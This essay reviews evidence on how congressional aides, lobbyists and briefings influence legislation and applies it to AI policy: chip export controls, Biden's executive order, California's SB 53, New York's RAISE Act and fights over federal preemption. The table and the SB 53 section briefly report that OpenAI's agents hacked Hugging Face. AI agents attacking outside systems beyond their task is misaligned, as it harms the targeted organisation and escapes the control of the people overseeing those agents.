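A job in the right office reduces risk only if the person in it changes what the office does. Political scientists have tested whether congressional aides, lobbyists and people who brief legislators have this kind of influence, though almost never on AI. Their results suggest that aides affect which bills members back much more than how members vote, and that most policy fights end with policy unchanged.

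### How much do aides affect what members do?

Because official records don't credit aides, researchers look at what happens when aides change jobs. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which cover 732 representatives and roughly 15,000 of their personal staff. About 2,800 of those staff moved between offices. If an aide moves from one office to another, and the first then produces fewer bills and the second produces more, the aide was probably productive. With thousands of moves, a statistical model can separate the aides' contributions from the representatives':

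$$y_{jt} = \sum_i \alpha_i m_{ijt} + \gamma_j + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

Here *y* is the number of bills from office *j* in quarter *t*, and *α* is what aide *i* adds. *m* is 1 if the aide works in that office in that quarter and 0 if not. *γ* includes the representative's own contribution and anything else permanent about the office. *τ* covers whatever affects every office in that quarter, and *ε* is noise.

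Kao and Ji conclude that staff account for about 40% of the gap in output between high- and low-producing offices. If one office backed 25 new bills in a quarter and another backed 15, staff would account for about four of the ten extra bills. Their main estimates for the number of bills range from 37% to 49%, depending on the method. A further check, meant to allow for aides changing offices for reasons related to productivity, gave 85.5%, but its margin of error was so wide that they don't rely on the exact figure.

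That 40% is the combined contribution of a team that averages 13 people, and individual contributions are very uneven. The median aide adds almost nothing, partly because most personal staff don't work on legislation, but a handful of aides add as much as a typical representative. Aides also became less productive when they were promoted to chief of staff, a job that is mostly management.

Personal staff matter less in the middle stages, after a bill reaches committee. They explained only 20% to 25% of the gap in bills that left committee or passed the House, but about 40% of the gap in bills that became law. Kao and Ji suggest that committee staff and party politics dominate the middle stages, while the final negotiations with the Senate and the White House need more people and contacts.

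An aide's effect began in the quarter they arrived and ended in the quarter they left. So someone who leaves a House office for a think tank after two years can't count on the office to continue their work, though any law they helped pass would remain.

The number of bills is a crude measure of influence. It includes every bill that a member backed on the day it was introduced, about 16 a quarter on average, so it probably includes many that other offices wrote. The estimates of aides' influence also include the effect of anything that follows them from job to job, such as a lobbyist who keeps supplying them with ideas.

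#### A much smaller estimate

Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, asked whether members who had employed the same aides behaved alike. They studied the seven Congresses from 1997 to 2011. Their model predicts a member's score from the member's own characteristics and from the scores of colleagues linked to that member by shared staff:

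$$y = X\beta + \rho W y + \varepsilon$$

*X* contains characteristics such as seniority and party, *W* shows which members shared staff, and *ρ* measures how much members who shared staff resemble each other beyond what those characteristics predict. One outcome was a legislative effectiveness score, which is higher for members who move more bills forward, with important bills counting more. The average score was about 1.

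For members who had shared senior staff, such as a chief of staff or legislative director, *ρ* was 0.043, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.10. If the colleagues linked to a member scored one point higher on average, the member would score about 0.04 points higher. When Montgomery and Nyhan also included lower-ranking policy staff, the estimate fell to 0.013, too small to distinguish from zero. Senior staff alone had no detectable effect on voting records, while the wider group that included lower-ranking staff had a very small one (0.028). Party and district already explained around 90% of the differences in how members voted, which left little for staff to influence.

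Some of this similarity may come from hiring, since an effective member might look for an aide from another effective office. Montgomery and Nyhan tested for this by linking members who didn't yet share senior staff but later would, so the aide couldn't yet have influenced both. The resulting estimate was 0.027 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its margin of error was wide enough to include the main result. They therefore advise some caution about treating their findings as entirely causal. A later test in the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico found no consistent evidence that legislators who shared personal staff voted alike.

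The two House studies seem to disagree about how much staff matter because they measured different things. Montgomery and Nyhan's method works best if aides' influence on an office lasts after they leave, because only then would their old and new offices look alike. Kao and Ji found no such lasting influence. An aide could therefore greatly change each office while working there and have little effect on the older study's results. That makes its small coefficients weak evidence against staff influence, though they do suggest that someone who joins a member's staff should not expect to change many votes.

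#### Who benefits from an experienced aide?

In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018), Crosson and colleagues studied House members from 1994 to 2013 and found that experienced staff mostly helped committee chairs and the most junior members. This makes sense because a chair has the power to move bills but needs people who can write and negotiate them, while a new member doesn't yet know how the House works. Many members in between may have enough experience of their own but too little power for a skilled aide to use. The study compares offices that chose their own staff, so ambitious members may simply have hired better people.

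Kao and Ji similarly found that effective aides added more when they worked for effective representatives, so a talented person who joins a weak office may achieve little. In January 2027 the House will have new Democratic chairs and many new members, the two groups that seem to gain most from experienced help.

Staff cuts provide another test, but they usually affect every office at once, leaving no comparison group. An exception came in 1995, when the House abolished legislative service organizations, which were groups of members with their own staff. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes research finding that the members who had led these groups became less effective after losing the staff. They also lost a platform and perhaps some status, so the loss of staff may not explain the whole decline.

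### Do aides know what voters want?

Aides also influence members by telling them what their constituents think, and the aides are often wrong. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed the top policy staff in congressional offices in August 2016. They asked what share of the member's constituents supported each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates from large public surveys.

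Staff misjudged opinion on all five issues. Among them, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Aides in competitive seats were generally no more accurate than those in safe ones. Errors were larger among aides whose own views differed from their constituents', and among those who had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership ones.

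Two experiments in the survey suggest how interest groups affect staff. The first estimated that about 45% of senior aides had changed their opinion of a bill after an interest group gave their member a campaign contribution. It was a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. Half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two halves' average counts is used to estimate the share of people for whom that statement is true. In the second experiment, aides considered letters from businesses more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary people.

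Only 101 people answered, a response rate of 9.6%, so the 45% is a rough figure. Respondents resembled senior staff in general on most characteristics, but 54% worked for Democrats, compared with 43% of all senior staff. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also say they measured staff beliefs, not policy outcomes.

Better information about constituents' views can change how legislators vote, at least in a state legislature. Before a special session in New Mexico in 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote with their constituents. An AI policy advocate could copy this fairly cheaply by giving each office a good poll of its district. The poll would have to be honest, though, and it could easily show that voters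 care more about data centers or jobs than about catastrophic risk.

### What are a lobbyist's contacts worth?

The best evidence on connections comes from lobbyists who used to work in Congress. Federal rules require lobbying firms to disclose how much each client pays and which lobbyists worked for that client. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines how former aides' revenue changed when the politician they had worked for left office. The lobbyist loses the connection at that point but keeps the same skills and knowledge of Congress.

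Using lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for the median former aide. Revenue hadn't been falling beforehand, dropped within six months, and was still about 20% lower three years later. They found no significant average effect for former House staff. The loss depended most on the politician's power. Lobbyists lost 36% when the senator sat on the Finance Committee, 31% when the senator sat on Appropriations, and 35% when a representative sat on Ways and Means, the House's tax-writing committee. Lobbyists whose old boss sat on none of the main money committees had no measurable loss.

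A lobbyist's contacts among staff may be worth more than a connection to one politician. McCrain (2020), in *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress*, matched lobbying reports from 2000 to 2016 with the job histories of former aides and counted how many of each lobbyist's old colleagues still worked in Congress. An increase of one standard deviation in these contacts predicted 18% more revenue in the first year. In a summary of an earlier version, McCrain estimated that going from 70 contacts to 128 was worth $155,000 a year. This evidence is weaker than that from departing senators, because lobbyists with many contacts may also be better at the job in ways the data don't capture.

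Lobbying firms also earn more when their lobbyists move into government. Egerod and McCrain found that a firm's revenue rose by 36%, or about $320,000 a year, when it gained a connection this way. Connections to congressional offices were worth more than connections to agencies. According to LegiStorm, 125 lobbyists took jobs in Congress in 2025, up from 77 the year before, and 91 of the 125 were Republicans. An AI safety group whose researcher becomes a Senate aide presumably gains some access in the same way, though nobody seems to have measured this.

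#### Why revenue isn't influence

A lobbyist can earn revenue without affecting policy. Suppose an AI company pays a former aide $200,000 to arrange meetings with the Senate Commerce Committee. The company makes its case, and the committee does what it was going to do anyway. The company might still hire the same lobbyist next year, because early news of a bill helps it plan or because it doesn't want to be the only company without a lobbyist. Revenue shows that clients value access. Clients presumably expect something in return, but Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say that they have no direct evidence of a payback.

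A few researchers have looked at outcomes closer to policy. *Policy Consequences of Revolving-Door Lobbying* links former officials' lobbying to earmarks, which are funds Congress sets aside for particular projects, and finds the largest additional effect among clients who spent little on lobbying. But earmarks are unusually easy to win, since one member can often secure them and few people have a reason to object. A law requiring AI companies to test their models is harder to pass because it has powerful opponents and needs a majority in both chambers.

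The prospect of a lobbying job also seems to change how aides behave before they leave Congress. Shepherd and You found in *Exit Strategy* that members who employed future lobbyists produced more legislation, especially in those aides' last term. These members also sponsored more bills on health and commerce, the subjects that lobbying clients most often care about, and gave lobbying firms more access. If AI companies become major employers of former aides, some staff may write AI bills with their next job in mind. The finding is a correlation, and energetic aides may both write more bills and get more job offers.

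### Do briefings and emails change legislators' minds?

Experiments can answer this question better than job histories can, because researchers randomly choose who gets the information. Adam Zelizer spent a couple of years working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state legislature, where he met with about 75 legislators to brief them on bills (Niskanen Center, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*). Legislators were randomly assigned to hear about particular bills. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) used this random assignment to test whether policy research affects support for pending proposals.

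In two field experiments, the information also spread to colleagues who hadn't had a briefing and significantly affected their positions, even late in the debate (Poliscidata, *Cue-Taking Persists Late in Policy Debates*). Zelizer (2019) concludes that changing one legislator's mind can lead others to follow (*When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*). Someone with time for only ten meetings therefore has reason to choose the ten legislators whom colleagues already consult on technology.

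Messages from voters can also influence legislators. Daniel Bergan ran an experiment in New Hampshire in which supporters of public health groups emailed randomly chosen legislators about a bill on smoke-free workplaces. The emails raised support for the bill by roughly 20 percentage points, a large effect for so little effort. But each of the New Hampshire House's 400 members represented only about 3,300 people. A member of the US House represents about 760,000 and gets far more mail, so a few emails there would probably matter much less.

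However, *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments on lobbying across two state legislatures, none of which showed an effect on legislators' support.

#### Why the results differ

Who delivered the message is probably part of the explanation. Zelizer gave briefings on behalf of a caucus that legislators had formed, and Bergan's emails came from voters. Legislators have good reason to discount what a lobbyist for an outside group tells them, because the lobbyist has an obvious interest in their decision. The bills also differed. A legislator who has never thought about a minor bill can change position without consequences, but one who has already promised a vote to party leaders can't.

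Small samples may explain some of the rest. Suppose that 60 legislators get a briefing, 60 don't, and about half of each group supports the bill. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 18 percentage points, so the experiment could easily fail to detect a 10-point effect, even though that would be a lot to gain from one meeting. With samples this small, statistically significant estimates also tend to be too large, so Bergan's 20 points may be too high.

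Conversation among legislators can also hide an effect. If a briefing raises support by 10 points among those who attend, and their conversations with colleagues raise support by 6 points in the comparison group, the measured difference is only 4 points. This can partly reconcile Zelizer's findings that information spreads among legislators and that lobbying has no visible effect. But the null results come from four separate tests, and the simplest explanation is that a typical lobbying contact on a typical bill has very little effect.

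### How often does policy change at all?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner and colleagues, provides the best base rate for how often policy changes on lobbied issues. They chose 98 issues by interviewing Washington lobbyists, selected partly at random, and asking each about the issue they had worked on most recently. They followed these issues from 1999 to 2002. After four years, policy hadn't changed on about 60% of them.

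Somebody was already paying a lobbyist to work on each of the 98 issues, so an idea that exists only in a think tank report is surely less likely to become policy. The 40% is the chance that a policy changes, and any one person's chance of causing the change is lower, because many people worked on each side even where policy did change. Someone who spends four years on a single federal issue should expect the law to be much the same at the end.

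The side with more resources lost surprisingly often, partly because rich and poor groups tended to be on the same side of an issue, and partly because defenders of existing policy need to win at only one of many stages. This is somewhat encouraging for AI safety groups that have fewer lobbyists than the industry. The advantage of defending existing policy also helps explain why federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they had stopped bad policies more often than they had started good ones.

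When policy did change, it often changed a lot. Years of failure may therefore be weak evidence of what will happen once a policy window opens, and a four-year study can't measure the value of having a proposal ready for a crisis in the tenth year.

### What do briefing campaigns on AI risk show?

The campaign group ControlAI has published some of the most detailed reports of this kind of work. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians on the threat from advanced AI, and by December more than 100 had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. This is good evidence that politicians will listen to warnings about human extinction and that many will publicly endorse them. Before the campaign, advocates could reasonably have feared that politicians would refuse to meet them.

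It is much less clear how many of these politicians the briefings persuaded, because ControlAI had no comparison group. People who accept an invitation to discuss AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who ignore one. AI was also constantly in the news, so some would have become concerned without a meeting. And signing a statement is a much smaller political risk for a backbencher than voting against their party.

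A campaign could fix most of this at little expense. It could invite a random half of 200 offices in the spring and the other half in the autumn, then compare what the two groups had said, asked and sponsored by the end of the summer. The comparison would have to include offices that refused the invitation, or the same bias would return. Every office would still be offered a briefing, and the campaign would learn whether its meetings work before running them for another year.

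Surveys of officials have a similar weakness. In polls by the Congressional Management Foundation, more than 90% of staff said that contact from constituents would be important to an office's decision on an issue, but few aides would tell a pollster that voters don't matter. Offices do take some account of this contact. Staff told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that they log calls, emails and letters, and often include the totals in their advice on how to vote. But the same staff gave more weight to letters from businesses. When officials say that a briefing was useful, they may mean only that it was clear and that they liked the person who gave it.

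### What transfers to AI?

The results on aides probably apply fairly well to AI bills. These bills are technical, most members know little about them, and the parties haven't fully taken sides, so an aide has more room to shape a member's position than on abortion or taxes. Kao and Ji found that staff accounted for about 80% of the differences between offices on less partisan questions, while representatives accounted for most of the differences on the main left-right scale. However, less partisan questions explain only a small part of how Congress votes today. If AI becomes a normal party issue, aides will probably lose much of this freedom.

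Experiments in state legislatures are most relevant to the states, where members have few staff and many AI bills start. They are less relevant to Congress, where an office may hear from Meta, Anthropic and several advocacy groups in the same week. A legislator can learn something new from a first briefing on an obscure subject, but rarely from a tenth briefing on a well-known one. AI was already a prominent issue in the 2026 elections, so the briefings that worked best in 2024 may work less well in 2027.

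The evidence is thinnest for some of the jobs that seem most important. Both House studies cover personal staff, and Montgomery and Nyhan left out committee aides because they usually couldn't link them to particular members. Kao and Ji cite Ommundsen (2023), who found that committees with experienced staff produced more legislation, but that is a correlation. None of these studies estimates what one tester at CAISI, or one engineer who writes chip export rules, adds to a decision, so someone choosing between Congress and an agency can't use this research to tell which has more influence.

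Counting bills also misses the kind of influence that people concerned about catastrophic risk most want. Getting one definition right in a law on dangerous capabilities adds nothing to an aide's count, so an aide who does this looks less productive than one who writes six bills about deepfakes. Researchers could study wording by comparing successive drafts and asking who suggested each change, but offices rarely release drafts, and several people may claim credit for the same good clause.

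The 60% base rate is probably the hardest result to apply to AI. Most of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed had existing policies and established groups to defend them. AI has fewer settled rules, which may make change easier, and it can create a crisis faster than most subjects can. But where federal law barely covers frontier AI, the usual advantage of the status quo goes to companies that don't want federal limits. It helps safety advocates only when they are defending something that already exists, such as a state law threatened by federal preemption. AI also keeps advancing while Congress does nothing, so the public may face much more risk after four years of unchanged policy.

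## What have people working on AI policy changed so far?

Congress still hasn't passed a law requiring frontier AI companies to address catastrophic risk. But the executive branch and several states have acted since 2022, and people who went into policy because of AI risk worked on many of those decisions. The clearest results that haven't been reversed are safety laws in California and New York, and the defeat of a proposed federal ban on such laws. For most of the other decisions, there is good evidence that these people were involved but little evidence that the outcome depended on them.

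The table compares five cases using the same questions. A person's role counts as documented if a public record shows it or an institution involved has confirmed it. Having held a relevant job at the time isn't enough. Supporters of policy careers have a reason to exaggerate what people in those careers achieved, and so do critics who think a small network of donors and researchers has captured AI policy.

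| Decision | Best-documented role | Main rival explanation | Did it last? | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, 2022 | Researchers proposed equipment controls, then joined the White House | Both parties wanted to be tough on China | Partly, with repeated changes | Slowed China's access to chips, wider effect unclear |
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | RAND staff helped to draft it | Public alarm after ChatGPT | No, but states copied parts of it | Probably small |
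| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Legislators and advocacy groups wrote and sponsored the bills | A governor's panel, and companies that accepted weaker rules | Yes, so far | Probably a small reduction |
| Defeat of the ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise | Governors, child safety groups and musicians | Yes in Congress, but the White House tried other routes | Depends on what states do |
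| Federal AI bills, 2026 | Representatives Moran and Lieu introduced two of them | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face | Not law | None yet |

### Chip export controls

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded a limit on computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition targeted AI because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

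By the time the US restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022, several researchers who had studied such controls had worked in the White House. Jason Matheny founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and joined the White House in March 2021. Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, both formerly at CSET, worked on technology at the National Security Council. In 2020 Khan and a colleague, Carrick Flynn, had argued for restricting chipmaking equipment so that China would have to keep buying chips from democracies. The 2022 rule did restrict the equipment, but it also cut China off from the best foreign chips, which fits poorly with their aim of keeping China buying them.

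The public record therefore shows who published part of the idea and who later held relevant jobs, but not who chose the thresholds or convinced Biden. Matheny had left to run RAND about three months before the rule came out.

Some controls would probably have come anyway. The first Trump administration had already blacklisted Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, from selling them to China. A national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended tighter equipment controls in March 2021, though Matheny was a member, so its recommendation isn't entirely independent evidence. The researchers' most likely contribution was to bring the controls forward and aim them at computing power for AI instead of at particular companies, but nobody has a good way to measure the size of this effect.

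The details of the rule mattered a lot. Nvidia cut its chips' data exchange rate to 400 gigabytes per second and kept selling them in China, first as the A800 and then as the H800. Commerce didn't close this gap until October 2023. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. An official who got the condition on data exchange rate dropped in 2022 would have made a real difference, unless senior officials knew about the gap and accepted it as a compromise.

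Presidents have since both tightened and loosened the controls. Biden extended licensing to most of the world in January 2025, and Trump scrapped that rule in May, just before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip in China. The first licences came in May 2026, but these sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

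In November 2026 Commerce tightened its export controls on AI chips again. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page rule meant to stop companies from China and other embargoed countries from getting round the controls through third-party data centres. Exporters also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce thinks buyers are unusually likely to pass them on. Commerce staff presumably spent months on a document this long, but a scandal involving Nvidia may have affected the timing more than any official did. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive amid the scandal, which involved a business associate at the Chinese company Megaspeed. Some of the chips from $12 billion in deals between the two companies may have ended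 up in China.

Congress could now make some limits harder for a president to undo. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July members moved three export control bills towards the annual defence bill, prompting Beijing to object. One, from the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would require location tracking on advanced chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42–0. Another would press allied countries to restrict chipmaking equipment. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google lobbied hard against the bills, while Anthropic did not join them. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The 42–0 vote suggests that concern about China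 explains most of this progress, though the bills still needed people to work out what a chip tracker should do.

Whether the export controls lowered catastrophic risk depends on which risk is considered. They have probably made it harder for the Chinese military and Chinese AI companies to get computing power. They reduce the risk of an AI takeover only if American companies use their lead to be more careful, which the controls don't require.

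### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its strongest safety provision required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had reached that threshold at the time. The provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order also gave agencies more than a hundred other tasks, from writing guidance on testing to screening orders of synthetic DNA.

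The order provides better evidence of individual influence than the chip controls do. In December 2023 POLITICO reported, and RAND confirmed, that RAND staff had helped to draft it. They included Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, and Jeff Alstott, a researcher who had worked in the White House. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The article presented this as a worrying degree of influence for one funder, while RAND described its work as ordinary technical help.

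Both descriptions can be true, but they don't show what RAND changed. The order's reporting rules resembled ideas that Matheny had put to Congress earlier that year, but other people had suggested similar ones. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the White House's work on AI, and Ben Buchanan, another former CSET researcher, advised on it. With this many people involved, it would be hard to credit any one of them with the reporting threshold, even with all the drafts.

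Biden would very likely have issued some kind of order without RAND. ChatGPT had made AI a major public issue, and seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden grew more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. Outside experts probably had the most influence on the technical provisions, such as what companies had to report and at what scale.

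The order lasted less than 15 months. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A permanent reporting rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024 never took effect. The repeal was mostly due to party politics, and better drafting would not have prevented it.

Parts of the order outlived it, so its lifespan understates the drafters' influence. The government's model-testing body survived under a new name, and the Trump administration kept the requirement for agencies to have chief AI officers. The 10^26 threshold, which a small group of officials and advisers settled on in 2023, also reappears in California and New York laws, where it helps determine which companies are regulated.

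The order's direct effect on risk was probably small. Commerce collected safety information from companies in 2024, but no public evidence shows that a report under the order led a company to delay or change a model. Trump's June 2026 order brought back one of the earlier order's aims, early government access to capable models, but only as a voluntary scheme.

### California and New York

California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, so records show some of the groups that helped bring about its AI laws. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and the youth-led advocacy group now called Encode. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got some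 of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous. That argument supports a broader bill, so pressure from industry and other Democrats may explain the veto better.

Newsom then asked a panel of academics to propose an alternative. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the panel recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, under way, and in July he expanded it along these lines. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

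| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | All with a covered model | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
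| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

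The main change is in what the law can punish. SB 1047 could have punished a company for being careless about a catastrophic danger. Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety plan and mainly breaks the law if it fails to publish the plan, departs from it or lies about it, so a company with a weak plan can comply by following it.

New York also weakened its bill, and did so faster. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Hochul signed it in December only after the sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with California's. They kept their shorter reporting deadline and got a new state office to oversee the companies. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

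#### Who gets the credit?

Wiener, Bores and Gounardes have the strongest claim to have changed policy of anyone in these five cases. Few other legislators were working on catastrophic risk in 2024, and each of the three got a bill passed into law despite well-funded opposition. Bores has a computer science degree and worked as an engineer, which probably helped with the details of the legislation. If Wiener had worked only on housing, his best-known subject, California might still have passed an AI transparency law, but probably later and with less about catastrophes.

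The sponsors clearly shaped the bills, but their effect on the outcome is less clear. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led to a panel that helped produce SB 53. Advocates can reasonably say that their defeated bill made SB 53 possible, and Newsom's allies can just as reasonably say that he got a sensible law by rejecting a bad one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the signing, which made it harder to argue that the law would drive AI companies out of California. Companies also had less to fear from SB 53 than from SB 1047, and their lighter opposition may explain its success just as well as the advocates' work does.

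#### What companies have done

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic published a compliance framework the month before and said it already did much of what the law required. Several of its rivals probably did too, because sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union's AI Act requires similar documents from many of the same companies. The law's most important addition is that a company now risks a fine if it quietly drops a promise. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

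Compliance has been hard to judge from outside. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI argued that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends heavily on the wording of a document it wrote itself.

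The hack of Hugging Face in July exposed a larger gap in SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the agents' attack apparently caused neither. Irwin found that only Representative Moran's bill, which has not passed, would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack, which implies that SB 53 would not have. California has since sued OpenAI over the hacking, as Johnson also reported, so the state has other laws it can use.

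SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably lower the risk slightly. They make it easier for outsiders to notice when a company breaks its own rules, and they give employees some protection if they speak up. Neither law gives its state a general power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate version instead tied broadband funding to a state's agreement not to regulate AI. On June 29 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a milder five-year version. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the provision. The amendment passed 99–1 early on July 1.

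The ban had far more support than the vote suggests. Once the deal collapsed, the ban's supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it, and Cruz voted to remove it too. A day earlier, a few Republicans could have decided the outcome either way.

Blackburn's change of mind is therefore the most important documented action by an individual. She said the compromise didn't do enough to protect children, artists and conservatives from big technology companies. Her state, Tennessee, had recently passed a law to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices, which gave her a good local reason to object. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, unions, child safety groups and conservative activists such as Steve Bannon had also opposed the ban.

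AI safety groups also lobbied against it, and some have described the vote as their victory. They helped organise the opposition, but it would have been large without them, and Blackburn didn't give catastrophic risk as her reason. If an adviser's conversation with Blackburn on June 30 changed the result, it was probably one of the most valuable conversations in the history of AI policy, but nobody has shown that one did.

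#### Other ways to override the states

After another attempt to preempt state AI laws failed in the 2025 defence bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission took the position, in a proposed policy statement, that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued against each of them, saying that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt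 state law.

Butler may be right about the law, but states can back down before a court decides. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, which the state had passed in 2024. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure wasn't the only reason for the change. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original act, local businesses disliked it, and the state had already delayed it once.

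Utah is a clearer example of federal pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state House, introduced a bill on frontier AI in 2026. The Trump administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate. A letter from a Republican White House can apparently stop a bill in a state that Republicans control, even with no legal power behind it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia still went on to defeat a sitting state senator and will join that chamber.

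Technology companies lost a fight over state AI rules in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) reported in March that the White House framework had prompted lobbyists to spend more of their time on Congress, since only Congress could turn it into law.

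#### A floor or a ceiling?

The main attempt at a federal AI law would now override less state law than it first did. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI rules for three years. One AI safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two representatives followed it with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas (disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports) but would leave alone general laws, protections for children and rules for people who use AI systems.

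On November 19 Trahan published a summary that went further and called for a federal floor. Unlike a ceiling, a floor lets states require more than federal law does, so New York could keep its 72-hour deadline even if Congress chose 15 days. Trahan hasn't released matching bill text. It also isn't clear who would decide whether a state law protects people more than the federal one, and each law could easily be stricter than the other in some ways.

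The election is the simplest explanation for the change, which came about two weeks after Democrats won the House. Before the election, Trahan needed a deal that Republican leaders would bring to the floor. Safety advocates had criticised the ceiling all year, and their analysis of the wording probably made it easier to know what to change, but that analysis had not been enough in July.

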